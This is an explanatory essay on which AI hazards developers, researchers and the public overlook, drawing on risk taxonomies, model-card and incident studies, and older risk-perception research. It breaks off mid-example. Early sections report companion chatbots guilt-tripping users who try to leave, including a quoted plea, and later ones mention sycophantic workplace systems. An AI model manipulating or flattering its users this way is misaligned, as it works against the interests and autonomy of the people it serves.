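# Which AI hazards do different communities miss, and why?

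## What does it mean to miss an AI hazard?

An AI hazard is a condition or behaviour of an AI system, or of the way people use it, that can lead to harm. Companies that build AI, academic researchers, safety engineers and ordinary users all make lists of such hazards, whether written or mental. These lists differ considerably from one another and from the record of harms that have occurred.

Companion apps such as Replika, Character.ai and Chai offer a chatbot as a friend, partner or confidant. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports an audit of six popular apps. A language model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and said goodbye, 200 times per app. One chatbot replied, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" On five of the apps, 374 of 1,000 replies tried to keep the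 user from leaving, by guilt, by hinting at a secret still to tell, or by a role-played grab at the arm. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, never did this, so companion chatbots evidently don't have to behave this way.

The tactics also keep people chatting, at least for a few minutes. In a follow-up experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with a purpose-built AI companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. Those who got a plain farewell sent an average of 0.23 more messages, compared with 3.60 for those told that the companion had "one more thing" to say. Curiosity and anger helped explain why people stayed, but enjoyment did not.

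Four people asked what could go wrong with such an app might give different answers. A developer might list crashes, sexual content and leaked chats, and count the longer sessions as a success, since these apps earn money from subscriptions, add-ons and advertising. A researcher might write "emotional dependence", or "sycophancy", a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. A safety engineer would probably describe something closer to a mechanism, in which the user signals a wish to stop and the system responds in a way that makes stopping harder. The user might write that the bot gets clingy, or write nothing. Many participants in the experiment answered the chatbot's pleading politely, and one told it, "You take care of yourself too".

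### Hazard, harm, incident, risk

In safety engineering, a hazard is a potential source of harm. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers can argue that an advanced AI system is safe, gives this definition and adds that the harm is physical, environmental or, increasingly, psychological. In the companion app, the hazard is the chatbot's habit of pressuring users who say goodbye. Harm is the damage someone actually suffers, such as when a user loses sleep or drops friends to spend time with the chatbot.

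An incident is an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm. That is the wording of Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, a paper for the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation. They count psychological harm as harm to health, so the companion app could in principle cause an incident without anyone being hurt physically. Their use of "hazard" differs a little from the engineers'. For them it means an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident, near misses included. For an engineer, the pleading habit is a hazard from the day the company ships it, even if no user has yet said goodbye. (The OECD notes also admit elements of a system's design and training, so the gap is narrower than the bare definitions suggest.)

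Risk adds to the hazard a judgement of how probable the harm is and how severe it would be. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) gives an example in which the hazard is a language model whose output encodes bias that harms some groups more than others, and severity and likelihood are listed in separate columns. Two people can agree that this hazard exists but disagree about how severe or likely the harm is.

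Assessors also fill in the columns at different times. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual order from international standards: planning, identification, analysis, evaluation, mitigation. Hazard identification, which means finding and describing what could go wrong, is part of the second stage. Assessors consider likelihood and severity only in the third stage, and only for what they wrote down in the second. In American aviation, for example, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should be rarer than one in a billion flight-hours, but assessors can check a failure against that limit only if they have already thought of it.

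A hazard missing from the list gets no rating at all, rather than a low one. If a team multiplies likelihood by severity for each entry and adds up the results, the missing hazard contributes zero, just as an impossible one would. Later stages can send people back to the list, and good practice repeats the whole cycle, but somebody has to notice something first. Soroush Pour, who runs a company that tests AI systems, told MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, that without a systematic list people miss things "by simply not being aware" of them.

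Some hazards are missed before identification starts, because people decide during planning which kinds of harm are in scope. If a company decides that its safety work concerns only catastrophes, a chatbot that pleads with lonely people will not come up, however carefully the team brainstorms afterwards.

### Three ways to miss a hazard

The simplest way to miss a hazard is for nobody to have named it. De Freitas and colleagues describe the tactics chatbots use when users say goodbye as previously undocumented. If they are right, a company could have worked through the published lists of hazards in good faith in 2024 and never thought to check what its chatbot says to departing users.

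A hazard can also be missed because it is named too vaguely for anyone to act on. "Emotional harm" covers the pleading chatbot, but it also covers many other things, so a tester wouldn't know what to try. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) often ran into this problem in *The AI Risk Repository*, which now holds 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks. They tried to code each risk by who or what causes it, whether it is caused on purpose, and when it occurs, but for 136 entries the source gave too little information. Other entries were too broad, such as "damage to political and economic institutions". The companion audit tested something more specific, which was whether an app's reply to a goodbye fell into any of six categories of pressure. Two people sorted the replies independently, and their agreement score was 0.91 or higher on every app, where 1 is perfect.

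People can also name a hazard without testing for it, or test for it and then give the results no weight. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), a survey from Google DeepMind, gave as an example of harm an AI system that becomes a person's trusted partner and uses the rapport to nudge them into unsafe behaviour. This closely resembles the companion case and was published two years before the audit. Yet the same survey found a pronounced shortage of evaluations for harms to human autonomy and integrity, the area that includes this example. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers of the most advanced models mostly decide what is acceptable by capability thresholds, which are levels of skill that trigger extra precautions. A harm that doesn't show up in what the model can do won't trigger those precautions, even if someone has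 tested for it.

These kinds of miss need different fixes. Asking more people, or different people, may turn up a hazard that nobody has named, but it won't help much with one that has been listed in a taxonomy for years and never tested. A team that names the pleading, measures its effect on users and concludes that the effect is trivial hasn't missed the hazard, even if its conclusion is wrong.

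### Missed, compared with what?

A blind spot is a hazard that a community regularly leaves out or underweights. Identifying one always requires comparing the community's list of hazards with another list. Coverage is the share of the comparison list that a person, group or method finds. Slattery and colleagues sorted the hazards they had collected from existing frameworks into 24 subdomains, then checked how many subdomains each framework covered. The average was 8 of the 24, or one third, with a range from one to 20.

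That result counts against the frameworks only if the 24 subdomains are the right standard. The repository covers only published, English-language frameworks of broad scope, and leaves out those devoted to a single sector or kind of risk. A machine-learning tool ordered the search results, and the team's stopping rules left 9,343 of 17,288 records unscreened as unlikely to be relevant. The entries aren't rated for likelihood or severity, so a framework that omits four minor subdomains scores the same as one that omits four serious ones. The subdomains are also broad, so a framework with a line about overreliance on chatbots can get credit for that subdomain without mentioning goodbyes.

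Records of real harm are an alternative, but they have different gaps. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, draws mostly on news coverage. Ziosi and colleagues point out that such collections tend to contain the events that drew the most attention, which may not be the most likely or the most harmful. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) add in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that victims of AI-enabled fraud often keep quiet out of embarrassment. News outlets also don't report when a user stays online an hour longer than intended, and records of past incidents can't include harms that haven't happened yet.

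A coverage figure compares the hazards a group names with those on a reference list, so it will not reveal hazards that both omit. If the group names a hazard that is not on the list, the list is incomplete.

### Manipulation by people and by systems

Interaction-driven manipulation means steering someone's beliefs, feelings or choices against their interests through exchanges with an AI system or AI-made content. Its two forms differ in who or what does the steering.

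In AI-assisted manipulation, a person plans to deceive someone and uses AI as a tool to do it. Bengio and colleagues describe scammers who clone a voice or fake a video to pose as an executive or a relative. Some have persuaded company executives to authorise transfers of millions.

In system-driven manipulation, the AI system itself steers its user, as the pleading companion does, whether or not anyone intended it. De Freitas and colleagues lean towards thinking the companion apps' tactics were deliberate, since they appeared after only four exchanges and the app built for wellness used none. But the audit recorded what the apps said, which can't establish why they said it. Bengio and colleagues suggest that manipulation can also arise without anyone planning it, because training a model on people's approval can reward it for manipulating them.

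Whether either form counts as manipulation in a given case is debatable. Bengio and colleagues define the term by the target's lack of full awareness. The farewell tactics don't fit that definition well, because in a sample of 250 conversations that continued after the plea, about three quarters of the participants restated that they wanted to leave, so they had noticed the attempt to keep them. A definition based on the user's interests fits better, but it requires showing that the user is worse off for staying, and the experiment measured time and messages, not wellbeing. The wider evidence on companions is mixed: some studies link heavy use to more loneliness and dependence, while others find that chatbots relieve loneliness or have no measurable effect. The pleading is a hazard on any of these readings, and the later columns cover how much harm it does.

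### Three layers and seven domains

Weidinger and colleagues distinguish three layers at which one can study a harm: capability (the system and its outputs), human interaction (what happens to people who use it), and systemic impact (effects on society, the economy and the natural environment). They use misinformation as an example. Testing the model shows how often it produces falsehoods, but whether anyone believes them depends on who is reading, in what setting and with what warnings. Whether public trust suffers depends on factors such as the presence of institutions that check facts.

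The same layers apply to the companion case. The audit, in which a model plays the user, belongs mainly to the capability layer because it shows how the apps respond. The experiment with human participants belongs to the interaction layer. Neither shows what happens to friendships in a society where tens of millions of people use a companion app, and an effect too small to detect in one user may matter at that scale. The layers are not ranked by importance, and researchers can work on all of them at once, though very few evaluations have gone beyond the capability layer.

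The layers describe where to look for hazards. The most common reference for kinds of hazards is the MIT AI Risk Repository, built by Slattery and colleagues, which has seven domains.

| Domain | What falls under it |
|---|---|
| 1. Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair treatment of groups, toxic content, systems that work worse for some people |
| 2. Privacy and security | Leaked or inferred personal information, attacks on AI systems |
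| 3. Misinformation | False or misleading output, loss of a shared sense of reality |
| 4. Malicious actors and misuse | Influence campaigns, surveillance, cyberattacks, weapons, fraud and targeted manipulation |
| 5. Human-computer interaction | Overreliance, emotional dependence, loss of human agency |
| 6. Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Concentrated power, inequality, lost or worse jobs, racing between developers, weak governance, environmental damage |
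| 7. AI system safety, failures and limitations | Systems that pursue goals in conflict with people's, dangerous capabilities, unreliability, opacity, AI welfare, interacting AI agents |

Manipulation has no domain of its own. Voice-clone scams fit in domain 4, but manipulation by the AI system itself is split between domain 7, which covers AI systems that manipulate people in pursuit of their own goals, and domain 5, which covers users who trust or rely on a chatbot too much. A companion chatbot that pleads with users to stay fits neither well. It is hardly acting against its makers, who profit from longer sessions, and a user who is trying to log off is not relying on it at that moment. An assessor could go through all 24 subdomains, tick the two closest, and never test how the chatbot responds when a user says goodbye.

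## Which harms do developers and researchers leave out?

In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) used the seven MIT domains to compare the risks developers describe, the risks researchers describe and the harms that have already happened. They took developers' risks from model cards, which are published with a model to describe what it does and where it fails, on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. They took researchers' risks from the MIT repository, which then held 967 risks from 43 frameworks, and actual harms from the AI Incident Database, which held 869 incidents as of January 2025. They concluded that developers concentrate on bias and technical failure, that researchers focus more on effects on society, and that both overlook fraud, manipulation and misinformation.

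There is strong evidence that developers and researchers leave out different harms, but the evidence that they overlook some of the same ones is uneven. The evidence is good that developers overlook fraud and thin that researchers do. There is almost no evidence that both groups overlook AI systems that steer their own users.

### What developers write down

Developers and researchers mostly write nothing about harms. In July 2024, Hugging Face held 765,973 model repositories, of which 461,181 had a model card. Rao and colleagues searched the cards for sections on risks, limitations, bias, misuse and similar topics, and found them in 64,116, or 14%. But 52,983 of these still had the default template, with the risks left for the developer to fill in, and others only referred to another model's card. Only 9,668 cards, about 2% of all cards, had anything substantive in these sections.

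Many developers had also copied someone else's risk section word for word. Rao and colleagues kept only the most downloaded card for each distinct text, which left 2,672. They suspect that people who adapt an existing model often copy its risk section unchanged.

Developers may leave the risk section blank even when they have thought of a hazard. *RiskRAG* (2025), which presents a tool that suggests entries for this section, reports that developers said they usually concentrate on the technical documentation and often neglect the risks. Companies may also keep fuller records internally, or on sites such as GitHub. The study therefore covers only what a small minority of developers chose to publish in one place, which may differ from what developers know.

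Rao and colleagues used GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to extract a list of risks from the cards. In their instructions, which the preprint of *The AI Model Risk Catalog* reproduces, they told it to find the sentences about risk and rewrite each separate risk as a verb and an object in at most 20 words, as in "Underperforms on non-English languages". On a sample of 50 cards, its output agreed with human annotators 90% of the time. GPT-4o produced 3,588 distinct risks. Two of the researchers reviewed these by hand and merged those that were very similar, which left 2,863 in the catalogue.

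GPT-4o also sorted the risks into the MIT domains. It classified each risk three times, and the team kept an answer only if it came up at least twice. Its answers matched human labels for 84% of a set of 50 risks and for 83% of the entries in the MIT repository. The team also checked the whole catalogue by hand and judged fewer than 1% of the entries misplaced.

Some of the disagreement arises because the instructions allowed only one domain per entry. One entry is about the risk that AI-generated content can spread false information, bias and leaked private data all at once. GPT-4o put it under misinformation, while the repository's coders had put it under discrimination. A deepfake scam is also both fraud and misinformation, but can count as only one.

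### Three columns of percentages

For the comparison, Rao and colleagues went back to all 37,401 mentions of risk on the cards, including copies, because the same risk can also appear repeatedly in research papers and news reports. The table shows each domain's percentage of the entries.

| Domain | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Discrimination and toxicity | 44 | about 40, together with domain 7 | 27 |
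| 2. Privacy and security | 3 | 12 | 8 |
| 3. Misinformation | 10 | 6 | 13 |
| 4. Malicious actors and misuse | 4 | 17 | 22 |
| 5. Human-computer interaction (overreliance, loss of agency) | 0.6 | 7 | 2 |
| 6. Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2 | 18 | 4 |
| 7. AI system safety, failures and limitations | 37 | see domain 1 | 24 |

Four in five developer entries concern bias or technical failure, and many are very specific, such as trouble with "texts longer than 128 tokens" or "biases toward anime female characters". These worries are reasonable, because the same two domains account for about half of the recorded incidents. Those incidents include an image search for "CEO" in which the first female result, after 11 rows of men, was a Barbie doll, and a warehouse robot that burst a can of bear spray and injured workers.

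Researchers write far more than developers about harms to society. Concentrated power, inequality, devalued work and environmental damage each make up 2 to 4% of researchers' entries, compared with 0.1 to 0.3% of developers' entries. Dependence and lost agency make up 7% of researchers' entries and 0.6% of developers'. Errors in sorting the entries could not plausibly produce differences of tenfold or more.

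Developers probably leave out some harms partly because a model card describes one model, often before anyone has built a product with it. A developer who publishes a speech recogniser can test which accents it handles badly, but has little evidence for predicting its effect on unemployment or loneliness. The developers' column may reflect the conventions of model cards as much as the developers' concerns.

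Leaving out malicious use is harder to excuse in this way, since it depends directly on a model's abilities. It makes up 4% of developers' entries but 22% of incidents. In one incident, scammers used deepfake videos to defraud immigrants to Canada of thousands of dollars. The closest developer entry that Rao and colleagues point to, for a text-to-video model, is "outputs realistic faces", which describes the ability but not its use for fraud.

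Developers have started to pay more attention to malicious use. Its share of the risks on model cards rose fourfold between October 2022 and July 2024, as models that handle images and video became more common.

### Attention is not coverage

Each category's share depends on how many mentions the other categories get. In the proportions above, 1,000 developer mentions would include 440 on bias, 370 on technical failure, 100 on misinformation, 40 on malicious use, 30 on privacy, 6 on overreliance and agency, and 14 on society and the environment. Removing half of the bias mentions would leave 780 in total. Misinformation would then rise from 10% to 12.8%, technical failure from 37% to 47%, malicious use from 4% to 5.1%, and overreliance and agency from 0.6% to 0.8%.

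Although 220 warnings are gone and nobody has named a new hazard, the developers' share for misinformation now matches the 13% in the incident record, so their apparent blind spot on that topic has disappeared.

By the study's figures, developers listed about twice as many distinct misinformation risks in 2024 as in 2022, though the falling percentage makes it look as if they lost interest. Misinformation's share of the risks on the cards fell from roughly 30% to about 10%. Over the same period, the catalogue grew from 474 risks to 2,863, so the number of misinformation risks rose from about 140 to nearly 290.

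Ratios between two domains don't have this weakness. Developers mention technical failure about nine times for every mention of malicious use, while the two are nearly equal in the incident record. Adding or deleting bias entries doesn't change the developers' ratio. Without new entries, malicious use would reach 22% of their list only if more than 800 of the other 960 entries were deleted. Developers do seem to give fraud and other misuse little attention relative to how often they appear in the news.

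Developers and researchers both cover all seven domains if coverage requires only one entry in each. Malicious use makes up 4% of the 37,401 mentions, or about 1,500, and even overreliance and lost agency, at 0.6%, account for more than 200. Both groups have named fraud and dependence in some form, so their failure is in describing these harms vaguely or giving them little weight.

Copied text also inflates the counts. If 500 people reuse a card that lists four risks, the count rises by 2,000, although only one person identified those risks. Rao and colleagues assume independent entries when they calculate confidence intervals for the differences between groups, so the intervals for developers are too narrow. It is hard to tell how far copying shifts the percentages. The paper gives the same leading figures, 44% and 37%, for the catalogue of unique risks as for the full set of mentions.

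### How big is the researchers' gap?

For researchers the supposed blind spot on malicious use is a difference of five points, 17% against 22%. Several things could account for it.

The labels come from different hands. The researchers' percentages rest on the repository's human coders, and the incident percentages rest on GPT-4o. When Rao and colleagues tried GPT-4o on the repository, it put 32 risks under malicious use that the human coders had placed elsewhere, which is 3.3% of the 967. If it is equally generous with incidents, a good part of the gap could come from the labelling. (It will also have missed some that belonged there, which would pull the other way.)

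The two lists also count different things. A framework names a kind of hazard once, however often it happens, while an incident database adds an entry for each event. The MIT taxonomy then had 23 subdomains, three of them under malicious use. A complete checklist with one line per subdomain would therefore give malicious use 13% of its entries, which would count as a blind spot under the study's test. Misinformation, with two subdomains, would get 9%. The researchers' 6% for misinformation is lower than that, so the case for a gap there is slightly better, though GPT-4o applied that label loosely too.

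The gap on fraud might be larger than the domain totals show. Of the 22% of incidents that involve malicious use, 15 points are fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, and the other 7 are disinformation, surveillance and influence campaigns. Cyberattacks and weapons, which concern researchers but barely appear in the news record, take up part of the 17%, leaving less of it for fraud.

The incident record has also shifted since January 2025. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page sorts 988 incidents by the same taxonomy. Malicious use makes up 283 of them (29%), and 193 of those fall under fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* attributes 35% of all incidents, and 57% of those from 2025, to malicious actors. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, systems that generate video, voices or images now account for about half of the reported incidents.

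The researchers' 17% looks much worse next to 35%, but a fair update would have to recalculate both figures, because the repository has grown from 967 risks to 1,725. The tracker's figures are also provisional. A language model sorts the incidents, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot check on only ten of them.

### A record made from news

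All of these comparisons use the incident record as the standard, but the number of recorded incidents depends heavily on who is counting and what they accept. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news story, to the AI Incident Database, and editors review the reports and group those about the same event into one incident. The 869 incidents that Rao and colleagues used came from 4,406 reports. By mid-November 2026 the database's numbering had reached 1828, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* page covers 1,600 classified incidents. The OECD's monitor, which gathers news automatically and counts hazards as well as incidents, lists about 19,565.

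The database also counts each incident once, regardless of its size. Incident 1824 involved a Taiwanese romance-scam ring that, according to prosecutors, used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people. Incident 1825 involved a driverless bus that hit a stone wall in Toyooka, Japan, and injured nobody.

The database's contents depend partly on what its editors happen to look into. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes the 148 entries added between May and July 2026. Reports of faked media around an election in Kosovo prompted Atherton to search the local press for earlier cases, so 14 of the 25 entries on political influence in that batch concern Kosovo. Atherton warns readers not to take such clusters as a measure of how often harms occur, and the warning also applies to the percentages that researchers compute from the database.

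Editors can correct for a neglected country by reading its newspapers, but it is harder to correct for a kind of harm that newspapers don't cover. Fraud is easy to report because it typically has a victim, a sum of money and a date, and sometimes a police report. A user's gradual dependence on a chatbot has none of these. Of the 11 entries on chatbot harms in Atherton's batch, at least nine involve a killing, an attack, stalking, a suicide or a suicide attempt, which gives an idea of what it takes for such a harm to be included.

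This also affects the fraud figure, because shares have to add up to 100%. Overreliance and lost agency make up 2% of the 869 incidents, or about 17. If the news misses nine in ten such cases and reports all the others, the true number would be about 174 and the total about 1,025. Malicious use would then fall from 22% to 19%, close to the researchers' 17%. The nine-in-ten rate is invented, but nobody knows the real rate, and the gap between 22% and 17% is small enough to depend on it.

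Rao and colleagues know that news coverage is an incomplete record of harm, but they take this into account selectively. When researchers write more about a harm than the news does, as with dependence or inequality, they call the researchers forward-looking and note that slow harms rarely make headlines. When researchers write less, they call it a blind spot. This is partly fair, because news reports can show that a harm occurs, but a lack of reports can't rule it out. Still, an incomplete record is a poor standard for how much attention each topic deserves.

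The subdomain "Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation" covers people who use AI to gain an advantage over others. It includes blackmail and fake investment pitches, as well as plagiarism and sexual images made to humiliate someone, which don't necessarily involve manipulation. The 15% is therefore an upper estimate for AI-assisted manipulation within that subdomain, though some deepfake propaganda in the neighbouring subdomain on disinformation would also count. Either way, it is well above the 4% of developer entries that cover malicious use of any kind.

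The study has almost no data to compare on system-driven manipulation, which the taxonomy splits between domains 5 and 7. The relevant part of domain 7, AI pursuing its own goals, makes up less than 1% of both developer entries and incidents. Overreliance and agency make up 7% of researchers' entries but 2% of incidents, so by the study's test researchers give the topic too much attention. Developers devote 0.6% of their entries to it, well below both figures, but 2% of 869 incidents is weak evidence for a claim about what they are missing.

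### Who gets hurt

Rao and colleagues classified incidents mostly by machine and by topic. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, read 499 incidents by hand from the AI Incident Database and a similar collection, AIAAIC. The incidents involved systems that produce text, images, audio or video. Two of the researchers coded each incident for who suffered, up to two harms, and every failure that contributed. If a report left it unclear whether anyone had been hurt, they assumed the worst plausible outcome. For example, when a chatbot persuaded its user to have a dog put down, they coded the incident as if the decision had been wrong.

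Malicious use contributed to 198 of the 499 incidents, or 40%. The next most common factors were problems with how developers had collected and used data (86), undisclosed or unwelcome use of AI (80) and hallucination, in which a system presents falsehoods as fact (56). Only six incidents involved a plausible use that the developer had failed to anticipate, though outsiders relying on news reports can seldom know what a developer anticipated.

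Most of those harmed were not using the system. They included the subjects of deepfake pornography, companies that lost money to a fake executive, and magazine editors who had to close submissions because they received so many machine-written stories. The largest category of harm, with 178 codings, consists almost entirely of impersonation and lost rights over one's work or likeness. In all but one of these cases, the harm fell on someone other than the user.

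This may explain why model cards contain so little about fraud. A developer who imagines a user being let down by the model will think of hallucination, which was the failure most often linked to harm to users. Imagining users won't bring to mind a mother who answers the phone and hears a clone of her daughter's voice, because she never used the software. Li and colleagues similarly argue that evaluations of a model's capabilities mostly address harm to its users, and that protecting everyone else requires looking at how people use the outputs.

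The earlier *Decoding Real-World Artificial Intelligence Incidents* (De Miguel Velázquez et al., 2024) found nearly the opposite. It used language models to classify 639 incident reports on AI of all kinds, and in the vast majority, the person harmed was the one interacting with the system. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI, which seems likely because deepfakes make up so much of their sample. Definitions may also contribute, since Li and colleagues count only people who interact with a system directly and on purpose as users. That would exclude, for example, a job applicant who doesn't know that software is screening their CV.

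The 2024 study also traced most incidents to the human-interaction layer. Rao and colleagues use this finding to explain the blind spot, arguing that such harms are hard to foresee because they depend on unpredictable human behaviour. But "human interaction" covers both a stranger who deceives someone with a deepfake and a chatbot that flatters its user, and nearly all of the incident evidence concerns the first kind of harm. In the 499 incidents, Li and colleagues coded political manipulation or interference 95 times, financial loss 52 times, coercion or manipulation of an individual four times, and over-reliance, addiction and loss of autonomy once each.

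Both source databases define an incident as a single event, and AIAAIC adds that it should be sudden. Li and colleagues acknowledge that harms that build up over time are unlikely to appear in either. The incident counts are therefore not good evidence that addiction to chatbots is about a hundred times rarer than impersonation.

### Speed, precision and politeness at work

If developers overlook some harms, incident reports might also reveal which of their preferences lead them to do so. De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) looked for these preferences in *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*. They used GPT-5 to pick out 286 workplace incidents from the 1,256 in the database as of November 2025. (The abstract gives the number of news reports about these incidents as 1,524, the methods section as 1,387.) In 214 of the incidents, the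 AI was doing one of 171 tasks for which they had survey answers.

The survey asked 202 workers and 197 developers what an AI system for a given task should be like, on 12 pairs of opposed traits such as fast or explainable, and imaginative or practical. GPT-5 then assessed, from news coverage of each incident, whether the system showed the trait that workers had not wanted and whether the incident would still have happened with the opposite trait. By this test, 179 of the 214 incidents, or 84%, involved a mismatch between the system and what workers wanted. In 74% of the mismatched tasks, the developers in the survey had preferred the unwanted trait. They tended to favour fast and basic systems where workers wanted explainable and precise ones.

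Both percentages are weaker evidence than they seem. The most common mismatch, in 59% of the affected tasks, was a basic system where workers wanted a precise one. Nearly any AI mistake can be classed as a lack of precision, so a high figure was likely. The developers in the survey also hadn't built the systems in the incidents, so their answers show what developers tend to prefer but are only indirect evidence of why a particular product failed.

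Amazon used an automated system to manage its Flex delivery drivers. The system dismissed people largely on punctuality, including drivers whom traffic or bad weather had delayed. An engineer told the press that people inside the company considered the programme a great success "whose benefits far outweigh the collateral damage". If that is accurate, they knew about the hazard and gave it little weight, so a longer list of risks would have made no difference.

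De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues distrust their most important result for manipulation, that systems that were too polite, at the expense of honesty, accounted for 0.4% of the mismatches. They advise against concluding that a tendency to please the user is one of the safest traits an AI system at work can have. They point out that sycophantic systems have caused severe harm in mental health, and that failures of this kind take time to surface and may never be newsworthy. To find them, they recommend studies that follow workers over months or observe them on the job.

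## Do experts and the public see different hazards?

Model cards, research papers and incident reports contain little from the people who use AI systems or are affected by them. Two recent surveys asked members of the American public what could go wrong with AI, and their answers differed from the lists of hazards that researchers have published. The difference is hard to interpret because the answers depend heavily on how the surveys worded the question. Psychologists and sociologists argued about expert and public views of risk for decades before chatbots existed, mostly over floods, nuclear power and the radioactive contamination of sheep, and their arguments help interpret the new surveys.

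### Forty-one causes of death

The research began with how well people can judge what is likely to kill them. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, asked Americans about 41 causes of death, from smallpox to heart disease. In one experiment, about 40 people learned that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year and then estimated the figures for the other causes. Their average estimate for botulism was 379 deaths a year, when the true figure was about two. For heart disease they estimated 25,900, when the true figure was about 738,000. (The averages are geometric means, which keep a few wild guesses from dominating.)

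In general, the participants overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones. This isn't very surprising, since anyone who guesses a middling number for every cause will do the same. But they also misjudged particular causes relative to each other. They thought that floods killed more people than asthma, when asthma killed nine times as many, and that accidents killed about as many people as disease, when disease killed 15 times as many.

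Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that newspapers were partly responsible for people's biased estimates of how common different causes of death are. The local daily they checked reported nearly ten times as many homicides as suicides, although suicide was more common, and it reported no deaths from diabetes. Participants who were told to avoid these biases could not correct for them.

The study became a textbook example of people fearing whatever is in the news. Nearly half a century later, Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, checked whether the pattern holds up. A search through 816 articles turned up two later studies, one German and one Swiss, that had measured both people's estimates and media coverage for most of the same causes. In all three countries the media overrepresented dramatic deaths, such as those from homicide and tornadoes. But people's estimates reliably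 exaggerated these deaths only in the original American data, and with all the data combined, the evidence pointed to no such distortion. Pachur's further analyses suggest that people rely on cases among those they know, more than on the news. (The comparison used rank orders, so it would miss any exaggeration that left the order of the causes unchanged.)

If people judge AI hazards in the same way, asking them could fill some of the gaps left by an incident record drawn mostly from news. Someone whose brother can't stop using a companion app knows of a case that newspapers are unlikely to report. But the same person might underrate voice-clone fraud if a relative who fell for it was too embarrassed to say so.

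### Dread and unfamiliarity

Deaths are only part of what people mean by risk. In a related study, the same group of psychologists asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, about 30 activities and technologies. The participants judged how risky and how beneficial each was, and what level of risk would be acceptable. They also rated each on nine scales, including whether people choose the risk, how soon it causes harm, how well scientists understand it, and whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers.

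This is called the psychometric method because it measures perceived risk with rating scales, as psychologists measure attitudes. Chauncey Starr, an engineer, had instead proposed working out acceptable risk from economic data, on the assumption that society's existing trade-offs show what people will tolerate. The League members' answers don't fit that assumption well, because the members generally thought current risks were unacceptably high, and the risks they perceived had little systematic relation to the benefits.

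The nine scales overlapped a good deal. When people rate a risk as new, for example, they also tend to rate it as poorly understood. Factor analysis, a statistical technique that replaces sets of correlated scales with a few composite ones, reduced the nine to two. After further surveys with longer lists, dread and unfamiliarity became the two standard factors. Dread combines ratings such as uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal, and unfamiliarity combines ratings such as new, invisible, delayed and unknown to science. The factors only summarise which ratings go together, and don't show that a feeling of dread causes anyone to judge a technology risky.

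Nuclear power scored high on both factors. The League members ranked it the riskiest of the 30 items, while a panel of 15 experts ranked it 20th. But the League members also put its death toll in an ordinary year among the lowest on the list, so they knew that reactors seldom kill anyone. The experts presumably knew that a reactor could have a catastrophic accident. Both groups had noticed the hazard but disagreed about how much it mattered. The experts' rankings followed expected deaths per year fairly closely, whereas the League members also counted the possibility of a disaster and the lack of control over it.

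A companion chatbot that pleads with its users would probably score low on dread, because people choose to use it and it doesn't cause mass deaths. It might score higher on unfamiliarity, since the technology is new and any damage is slow. If that is right, people would tend to give this hazard less weight than an AI system that helps someone build a weapon, even when they know about both.

### Are experts better judges?

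The well-known contrast between calm experts and an anxious public rests on limited evidence. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk*, reviewed the nine studies that had compared the two groups. They found little evidence that experts judge risk differently from the public, or more accurately. The early studies had weak methods, and in the later ones the experts and lay participants also differed in social and demographic characteristics known to correlate with risk judgments.

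A difference in gender balance could by itself make experts look less worried than the public. Suppose that men rate a hazard at 4 out of 10 and women rate it at 6, whether or not they are experts. A panel of experts that is 90% male would then give an average rating of 4.2, and a public sample with equal numbers of men and women would give 5.

There was even less research on accuracy. Wright, Bolger and Rowe's *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgements* found only one earlier study that had compared expert and lay judgements with actual death rates. Its 15 experts came closer to the true figures than the lay participants, but a group that small and varied is weak evidence about experts in general.

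Experts and the public may still judge hazards differently. A lack of good evidence for a difference isn't evidence that there is none, and nineteen places in a ranking of 30 is a big gap to attribute to demographics alone. But anyone who compares AI researchers with the public should first check that the two groups are comparable in other ways. It is also much harder to say who is right about AI, because Lichtenstein and colleagues could look up how many people died of asthma, but nobody has similar figures for how many people chatbots have manipulated.

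### What the hill farmers knew

Psychometric studies take the experts' facts as given and measure how the public departs from them. But the experts' facts can be wrong, as a case from northern England shows. In May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the hills of Cumbria, where farmers raise sheep. Wynne interviewed the farmers and recounts in *Misunderstood misunderstanding* that scientists and political leaders at first dismissed the effects as negligible. In June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas. It gave assurances that the ban would last about three weeks, but then extended it indefinitely.

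The three-week estimate relied on reasonable arithmetic and a wrong assumption. Nisbet (2026), in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*, explains that lambs lose about half of the caesium in their bodies every 12 days. Officials had measured radioactivity of 1,500 becquerels per kilogram in lamb, above the limit of 1,000. After 21 days on clean grass, that level would fall to about 450.

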